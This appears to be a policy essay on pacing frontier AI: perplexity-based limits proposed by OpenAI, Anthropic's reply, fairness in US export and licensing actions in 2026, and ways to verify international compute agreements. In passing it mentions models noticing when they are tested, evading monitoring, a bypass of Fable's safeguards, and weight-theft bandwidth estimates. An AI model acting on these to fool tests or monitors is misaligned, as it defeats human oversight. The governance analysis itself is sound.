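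OpenAI published its own losses going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki acknowledges that this shows competitors where the company stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length the passage containing the proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity (another name for the loss) reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, and today's auditing methods to work less well.

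He therefore wants developers to agree now on how they will evaluate such models. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow the first. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the broader idea of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

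Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as a threshold. If a developer finds an algorithm that is three times as efficient, its model's loss falls and the model reaches the limit sooner. The decay described above mostly disappears, at least for the first stage of training, because perplexity measures the result of training rather than the computing power used. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is much better than computing power alone for this reason, though possibly not the right measure for pacing.

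The measurement of loss also has to be very precise, because loss falls so slowly as computing power grows that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computing power. If loss fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05 (a figure chosen for illustration), the window from 0.70 to 0.68 would correspond to a 1.8-fold increase in computing power, and a 5% error in measuring loss would correspond to a factor of about 2.7.

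Errors of that size are easy to make when comparing companies. Developers split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage. One company splits the passage into 130 tokens and reports a loss of 1.54 per token, while the other splits it into 180 and reports 1.11. The second company would reach a common limit first only because of how it splits text. So a naive version of OpenAI's proposal would restrict OpenAI's main rival too early, whether or not anyone intended it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular bias.

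The choice of test text is harder. A company whose training data resembled the test would look closer to the limit than others. The text must also be new to every model, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of unseen data. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. An independent body could collect fresh text every month from agreed sources and publish it after the tests. It could also run a few old models on each batch to keep the scale steady. Companies would have little chance to train on the text before the tests, and anyone could check the results on models whose weights are public.

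Mowshowitz suggests that at first the trend within each company's own models matters more than comparisons between companies. Limiting each developer's rate of improvement would avoid the problem of tokens, but it would keep the leader in front, like the freeze in the example of A and B. A common limit works like the cap, stopping the leader first and letting the others catch up.

### Anthropic's reply

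Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

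A limit on loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, as given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, compare four OpenAI models on a combined capability score that Anthropic calculates internally. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own data support Kaplan. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart, which suggests that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after the first stage.

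Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust its training to make the reported loss worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. This objection matters more for a limit than for a published statistic, because developers have little reason to falsify a number that has no consequences.

His third objection is that limiting the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. It would also favour whichever companies are best at reinforcement learning, although its wording does not mention them.

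Pachocki partly anticipated the first objection by writing of perplexity "and other measurements", but he didn't say what the others were. Kaplan names three that he would track alongside loss: overall capability at the end of training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is progress, because Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative.

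This also brings back several of the problems with capability tests. A developer that games its loss would probably still show up on one of the other measures, which is a good reason to use all four. But a limit built on them needs at least four numbers and a rule for what happens when the measures give different results, and Pachocki's milestone adds a judgement about when developers may proceed. Perplexity is the easiest of the four for outsiders to check. The speed-up of AI research is probably closest to the danger that worries both companies, but most of the evidence for it is in records that only the developers hold.

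## Whether licences can be granted without favour

Legislators can write a threshold without naming anyone, but licensing requires an official to approve or reject each applicant. Buterin's first rule, not to write particular people into a mechanism, is therefore harder to follow with licences than with any other kind of limit. Officials can still treat applicants alike, as they do when they issue driving licences to millions of people. In AI, though, the official has probably met every applicant, and each decision may shift billions of dollars from one to another.

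### Permits officials must grant and permits they may refuse

Some rules that people call licensing give officials no power to refuse permission. Registration requires a developer to identify itself, and disclosure requires it to publish information. Officials can punish a developer for failing to comply, but can't stop one that has complied from going ahead.

American gun permit laws are called "shall-issue" if officials must grant a permit to anyone who meets the published criteria, and "may-issue" if officials can refuse someone who meets them. New York required people to show "proper cause" to carry a handgun in public until the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2022.

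The difference between shall-issue and may-issue rules matters most to an applicant who suspects favouritism. Under a shall-issue rule, a rejected developer can ask a court to compare its test result with the criterion. Under a may-issue rule, the court has little to compare. But a vague criterion can turn a shall-issue rule into a may-issue rule, because an official has far more discretion in applying "has adequate safeguards" than "scores below 20% on this test".

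Under Amodei's plan for slowing AI, as described in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), a model that can defeat common sandboxing (the barriers that confine a program during testing) would need certified alignment properties before release. An evaluator can observe whether a model gets out of a sandbox, but there is no agreed way to certify alignment, so whoever issued the certificates would have real power over which of these models were released.

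### Chips: from country tiers to a share of the revenue

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips for years, and in 2025 it moved from published categories towards individual deals. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and Russia stayed largely shut out. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, days before most companies had to comply. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

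In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of certain chips in China. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such exports case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them.

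Charging for exports needn't be unfair. A published levy at one rate for every exporter would resemble a carbon tax. But officials negotiated the 15% charge with two companies, and paying it doesn't make a chip less dangerous. The payment also gives the government a reason to approve the sale. At 25%, the government would lose $2.5 billion by refusing $10 billion of exports.

The tier rule openly favoured some countries over others, so it fails the first of the five questions. But any government could look up its tier and dispute it. A Chinese company waiting for a case-by-case decision can't do that, and neither can a smaller American chipmaker that wants to know its rivals' terms. An openly discriminatory rule may be easier to correct than one whose effects emerge from private talks.

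### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on this framework expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on one company.

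Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has much stronger safeguards, while only a few partners could use Mythos. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

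The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

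News Times reports that Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. He cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country. It also cites three official opinions, still on the department's website, that companies have long relied on to treat remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. A developer that read the published rules carefully would probably have concluded that it needed no licence.

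The restrictions ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos to organisations on an attached list, which Lutnick reserved the right to change "at any time". A third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable returned the next day, while Mythos remained available only to American organisations that the government had approved. The order lasted 18 days and Fable was offline for about 19, though Parekh counts twenty. For a developer six months ahead of its rivals, that is about a tenth of its lead.

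The order probably didn't reduce the danger much. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American order couldn't withdraw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The order did lead Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

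The government gives a different account. Axios reports that the administration believed Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). To judge favouritism, outsiders need the same evaluation of Anthropic's competitors. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for it within a week. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide.

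OpenAI faced restrictions too. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the government's request. OpenAI said it had "shared with the government" which partners were taking part, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 20 partners had access until the Commerce Department cleared a wide release. The public release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview (Quartz, 2026).

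Both companies lost two to three weeks, and officials vetted the customers of both. But Anthropic received an order backed by penalties after launch, while OpenAI received a request before launch. Kessler made the request sound less optional when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. A voluntary process backed by the threat of such an order works much like a may-issue licence, except that no statute sets criteria for it.

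The procedure also makes it easier to impose a restriction than to grant an exception. Kessler explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but that a letter like Lutnick's doesn't need their formal approval. Commerce could therefore act alone to stop Anthropic, while an application to resume would ordinarily go through all four departments.

### The NSA's request

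In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

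The NSA may have made the request to keep dangerous knowledge away from criminals and hostile states. But the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from a weakness that few others know about. The companies can't easily dispel the suspicion that this was its motive without describing what they found.

The scoring below is original.

| Question | Chip exports | Model restrictions of June 2026 | NSA request |
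|---|---|---|---|
| Does it single anyone out? | Countries by tier, then particular sellers and buyers | Two named models, then customers on a list | Two companies |
| Can outsiders check it? | The tiers, but not the bargaining | Barely, because the first letter gave no reasons | No, because the findings are secret |
| How many adjustable parts? | A few tiers and caps, later every sale | Every customer is a separate decision | The topics, the team and the length of the pause |
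| How often does it change? | The tier rule lasted four months | Three letters in 18 days | Too early to say |
| Does it reduce the danger? | Uncertain, and payment doesn't help | Slightly, if Anthropic's tests are right | Only while nobody else finds the same weaknesses |

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that others will be slow to make the same discoveries. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

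### When the evidence is too dangerous to publish

Buterin's rule of openness seems unworkable here. If officials published a working attack on widely used encryption to justify a restriction, they would cause the harm they wanted to prevent. The executive order has the same difficulty, since it has the NSA's director use classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

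Much of what the government has kept secret would be safe to publish. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House finished its voluntary testing framework by its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the contents on 10 September. Some test questions may have to stay secret, but it is hard to see how attackers would benefit from knowing how long a review takes, which official signs the decision or how a company can contest it.

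Evidence of equal treatment is also usually safer to release than evidence of danger. In June the Commerce Department could have run Amazon's prompts on every leading model and published only the success rates, which would not have revealed the technique. Much worse results for Fable than for the others would have justified singling it out, but if all the models had failed, the public would have known that the order was unfair.

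Officials can also prove later that they didn't change a secret standard to suit a friend. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find another file that produces the same string. Each January the NSA could write down its threshold and tests, add a long random number so that outsiders couldn't find the threshold by hashing guesses, and publish the hash of the whole file. Once the tests were obsolete, the agency would release the file and anyone could recompute the hash. This would stop officials from changing the threshold after seeing whose model was close to it. It wouldn't show that they had set the threshold fairly or marked the tests honestly, so the public would have to rely on independent reviewers with security clearances to check that.

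Cryptography permits a more direct proof. Suppose a company says it can forge a certain kind of digital signature. Independent cryptographers could choose a fresh message and a public key and ask for a valid signature. A valid signature would show that the attack works without revealing the method. But every rival would also learn where to look and that looking is worthwhile, which may be most of what a capable rival needs. And evaluators have no harmless way to demonstrate in public that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

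When a restriction is based on secret evidence, outsiders can still check that officials applied the same standard to everyone and didn't change it midway, but they mostly have to trust officials that the danger is real. That is a reason to give such restrictions a short expiry date.

### How much discretion Congress might grant

The most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would rely mostly on registration and disclosure. According to PolicyRisk, large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework, undergo annual outside audits and report incidents by strict deadlines. Duties would vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company that complied wouldn't ordinarily need permission to release a model.

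Officials would have discretion elsewhere in the scheme. The Commerce Department would license the auditors, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds restrict the power considerably, since a Secretary who wanted to suspend a model over a software flaw would have to claim that the flaw could cause harm on that scale. But the Secretary would still have to judge whether a risk is imminent. One Secretary might suspend a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a month, while another might wait until the chance reached 30%.

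Reporting would start much earlier than that. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was harmed. It also says that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. A broad duty to report and a narrower power to suspend fit Buterin's rules fairly well, because officials would get a lot of information but make few decisions.

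A draft bill that Senate negotiators were considering in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power is a may-issue licence, granted at officials' discretion, unless the law also defines "unsafe". An older bill, listed in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would instead bar developers from deploying advanced systems if they refused to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. A court can verify participation much more easily than safety, but a developer could take part, do badly and still release its model.

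None of this is law. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Until Congress acts, private letters remain available, and Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that they were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

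### Remedies and what they cost in safety

Published criteria are the most direct remedy. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and list them under an existing export category for newly controlled items. Any model with those features would then need a licence, whoever made it. The drawback for safety is that developers may design models to fall just short of the description, and a danger outside it goes unregulated until officials revise the list. Officials could use an emergency power with a short time limit to address such dangers in the meantime.

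Written reasons are less burdensome. American agencies normally must briefly explain why they turned down an application, but Congress exempted export controls from that duty and from most ordinary court review. Congress could end the exemption for AI models. Officials could still act first and explain within a week, putting any dangerous details in a sealed annex.

Deadlines stop an official from harming a company by never answering its application. The strongest kind is default approval, which grants the application if the official does not object in time, but drug regulation shows that this can be dangerous. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer there, kept thalidomide off the market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which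 restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress required the agency to approve each drug before sale.

A similar deadline for AI could let more dangerous models through. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models submitted are dangerous, that a full review catches 90% of those, and that 20% of reviews miss the deadline. Without default approval, one dangerous model gets through on average. With default approval, the average rises to 2.8, because the two models whose reviews are late get through, as do 10% of the other eight. Dangerous models may also take longer to review. If half of their reviews were late, 5.5 would get through. But if a missed deadline meant refusal, 18 harmless models would have to wait.

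Regulators still use default approval where a mistake would do less harm. An American company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. Similarly, if an AI regulator missed its deadline, the developer could be allowed to release its model to a limited number of customers, but would still need a decision before a general release.

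An appeal is useful only if it is quick, since a company that wins after six months may already have lost its lead. An emergency order could take effect immediately and lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel upheld it. Under this rule, the government would have had to defend its June order by the 26th, when it began to relax the order anyway. The panel could sometimes be wrong and put a harmful model back on the market. The procedure also would not help with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are out, so any review of those has to come before release.

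Rules on conflicts of interest should cover informants as well as officials. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider but also develops its own models, so its useful report came from a competitor. Ignoring such reports would be foolish, since rivals are often best able to find a flaw. A regulator could accept the report and run the same test on every company's models, including the complainant's. Barring officials who recently worked for a developer has a greater drawback, because few other people know how to evaluate these systems. Forbidding the licensing agency to negotiate a share of the revenue would not reduce safety.

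Auctions and lotteries remove the official's choice, but they make sense only when permits are scarce, for example if a government allowed two very large training runs a year. American regulators have tried both with radio spectrum. They compared applicants at long hearings until Congress allowed lotteries in 1981. In 1989 a group of dentists won the right to run a mobile phone service on Cape Cod and soon sold it for $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993.

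A lottery is as neutral as a rule can be, but its weakness for AI is that it ignores how careful each developer is. Suppose five developers want a single permit. The most careful would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the others would have a 10% chance. A lottery would produce an average risk of 8.4%. An official who picked the most careful developer only half the time would lower it to 6%. An auction could do better or worse than the lottery, depending on whether the richest developer is careful. Requiring every entrant or bidder to pass a safety test first would reduce the risk, but officials would have to decide what counts as passing.

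## Whether every party can check compliance without trusting the inspector

The owner of an AI data centre has good reason to keep visitors out, because the building may hold model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, the code and data behind them, and customers' private conversations. A rival country that has agreed to a limit has equally good reason to want to look inside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, treats this as a trade-off between transparency and security. It also notes that negative claims are harder to prove. A developer can show an inspector the training run it declared, but it can't easily show that it ran no others.

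A limit on AI development can have public rules and public results while its inputs stay private. The rule might be that no training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the result would be whether a given run complied. The inputs are the code, data and weights, which few people need to see if there is another way to verify the result. In elections, voters accept totals based on secret ballots partly because observers from rival parties watch the same count. Observers can't watch a training run that way, so researchers have turned to cryptography.

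### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A game shows how a zero-knowledge proof can establish a claim without revealing the data behind it. Suppose Alice says she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and Bob doubts her. If she showed him the coloured map, he could copy it. Instead she swaps the colours at random (every red country becomes blue, say), seals each country's colour in an envelope, and lets Bob choose one border. She opens the envelopes for the two countries that share it. If the colours differ, Bob learns only that these two neighbours don't match, which is true of any valid colouring. Alice then reshuffles the colours and they play again.

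If Alice is bluffing, checking at least one of the borders will reveal it. On a map with 100 borders, Bob has at least a 1% chance of picking such a border in each round. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that he still hasn't caught her is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

In the digital version, hashes replace the envelopes. Any claim whose evidence a computer can check efficiently can be translated into a colouring problem like this one, although practical systems use faster methods. In principle, a developer could therefore prove that a secret model came from a training run that followed a public rule. The game as described convinces only Bob, because an onlooker might suspect that he and Alice had agreed on the borders beforehand. Practical systems use a hash function to choose the challenges instead, so a government that took no part in the exchange can check the finished proof.

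The proof still covers only the calculation that Alice chose to describe. She may have a second data centre.

### From counting chips to proving calculations

The least intrusive check is a register of who owns which chips. Because so few companies design and make AI chips, sales records show where most of them went. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Small sites are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they think a site with 100,000 leading chips is hard to hide and one with 10,000 is probably findable, but that a search may become quite difficult below 100.

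Verifiers also need a way to confirm that registered chips are where their owners say. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares visits by inspectors with remote checks built into the chips. In one remote check, a server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres from the server. The verifier has to trust that nobody has copied the signing key out of the chip, and therefore has to trust the manufacturer. Even if the key is secure, the check doesn't show what the chip is doing.

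Inspectors on site can count chips, install cameras and confirm that idle machines are switched off, but they can't tell by looking whether a running machine is training a model or answering customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These methods have precedents and need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the staff can lie. The host also has to trust the inspectors not to steal anything.

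Sealed monitoring devices reduce the need to trust the inspector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute a hash of everything that passes. The auditor receives only the hashes but can later demand the data behind any of them. If the owner had altered that data, it wouldn't match the hash. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) adds a way to examine the data without removing it from the premises. The owner loads a random sample into an isolated computer there, which releases only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

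Auditors can detect cheating by checking a small random sample. If a data centre handles a million workloads a day and 0.1% of them break the rules, an auditor who checks 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. A government that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape detection in every check, so these checks may deter it even if each one is imperfect.

A hash can fail to match because someone cheated or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy an agreement, while excusing every fault would let cheats pass off violations as accidents. If one honest record in a million fails to match, a site that runs 3,000 checks a day will have a false alarm about every eleven months, and 1,000 such sites will have about three a day between them. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate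 an alarm and who has the final say on what caused it.

Cankaya's design doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Each side computes the hashes on its own devices and compares the results, while guards and cameras protect the wiring. The design treats any processor made abroad as untrusted, even after an inspection. By that standard, a country couldn't trust the chip in Buterin's soft pause if it was made abroad. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design as an open research problem, so countries can't yet rely on inspectors to find a hidden override.

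Chips that attest to their own workload require even more trust in the manufacturer. Such a chip records which software it loaded and signs the record with a secret key. Baker and colleagues think this approach could offer the clearest view of what a chip has done. But an American company designs most of the world's AI chips, and a Chinese official would want to know who else has the keys. An American official would ask the same about Huawei's chips.

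Cryptographic proofs of training would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but they would take a great deal of computing. Suppose that proving one step takes a million times as much computing as doing it, and that a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its hardware for proofs. It could then prove one step in a billion. Counting each token as one step, if the verifier picks steps at random, a developer that falsified a billion tokens would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one that falsified five billion would have a chance above 99%. The 4 × 10¹¹-parameter model in the earlier worked case needs about 2.4 × 10¹² operations to train on each token, so a billion falsified tokens would hide about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is small next to any threshold now in law. This estimate assumes that the false record of a token can't hide more computing than an honest one.

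| Method | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register and location checks | Mostly staff and paperwork | Physical checks could start immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Inspection on site | Staff, guards and some disruption | Available now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Sealed network taps | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost at its outer boundary, according to Cankaya; more inside | One to two years for a full system, according to *Introducing Plan A* |
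| Chips that attest to their workload | May require replacing insecure chips | Two to five years for strong versions, according to Scher and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Very high for each calculation, so only samples are affordable | A fallback until the technology matures, according to Cankaya |

Most of these estimates come from people who want verification to work, and some of the systems have been proposed but not built. Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run but expect that determined states could get around the chips and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress. A government that signed an agreement now would have to rely mainly on registers, visits and informants.

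### A treaty with two inspectors

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Their paper contains a full draft treaty that would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training an existing one with more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The ban would reach well below the frontier, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

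To enforce these limits, the treaty would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed need about a week to reach the threshold of 10²² operations but two years to reach the threshold of 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster just under the limit would be too slow for a banned run.

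These numbers are simple and public, but the checks are much less so. Before a medium-sized run could start, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The treaty forbids inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, but they could still remember a good idea, and a useful improvement to an algorithm may be short enough to describe in a paragraph.

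The United States and China would check each other fairly thoroughly, but everyone else would depend on them. Those two would be the only initial members of the council that runs the treaty, each with a veto, and the technical body would share information about declared runs with both governments to support their own checks. Countries such as Brazil or India could read the rules and receive assurances, but if Washington and Beijing quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations, other countries would have little evidence to support their suspicions. The treaty would also allow "differentiated" checks at facilities that matter to national security, with less physical access for foreign inspectors, and armies would presumably be the first to ask for them.

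Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information, give up America's lead and create openings for authoritarian abuse. The risk of abuse is greatest in the treaty's limits on research. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then four years from now a fifth of one chip could do what 16 chips do today, and no inspector could watch all the hardware capable of that work. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Governments would enforce this restriction by interviewing and gathering intelligence on people with the skills to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands of them.

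They reply that the current race is a greater authoritarian danger because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. The comparison is fair if a race is the only alternative. It is less persuasive against a limit that needs no surveillance of researchers, although such a limit would loosen as algorithms improved. They suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and more transparency as safeguards, but the draft's council has only two members.

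### Plan A and the Manchester Compact

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also starts with a deal between the United States and China. It would end most secrecy by having companies publish their algorithms, code and experimental results almost immediately. They would withhold the model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details. Customers' conversations would stay private, because the plan separates the data centres that serve the public from those used for research.

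Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the deal would leave each government in charge of its own companies, with no worldwide authority above them, but let every country check on the others. They report that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Both countries would raise the ceiling on capabilities by the same amount at the same time. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that China would welcome this because it is behind.

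Plan A comes closer to Buterin's rule on openness than the MIRI treaty does. A university in Nairobi could read the same logs as an American auditor, and a company planning to cheat couldn't predict what thousands of outside readers would notice. Alexander says other countries would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so they would have little power to act on all the evidence they could see.

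The weights need protection because anyone who stole them would have the finished model. Plan A would cap the information leaving a research site at about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. The cap alone would not be enough, because a thief using the whole connection could take a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, in under twelve days. The public database would make theft harder, because the thief would have to hide the weights in traffic that anyone can examine. If only a thousandth of the traffic could carry them unnoticed, the theft would take about 32 years.

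Full openness doesn't protect the algorithms, and the project accepts that. It guesses that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, compared with about a seventh under the most secretive arrangement it considered. The 1.5% of chips that investigators failed to trace would then run much better software. According to Alexander, the project calculates that a hidden Chinese programme of that size would still need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The project prefers to take that risk because it worries more about bad regulation, which it thinks outside experts could help to prevent if they saw the evidence. That judgement seems reasonable if the 1.5% is right. If the true figure were 10%, secret projects would have more than six times as much hardware and the same leaked algorithms.

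Plan A also partly addresses the danger that a collapsed deal would set off an even faster race. If the deal breaks down, Kokotajlo wants both sides to destroy the data centres built since it was made. Each side would have to be sure that the other could not save its own data centres. He and his colleagues give something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

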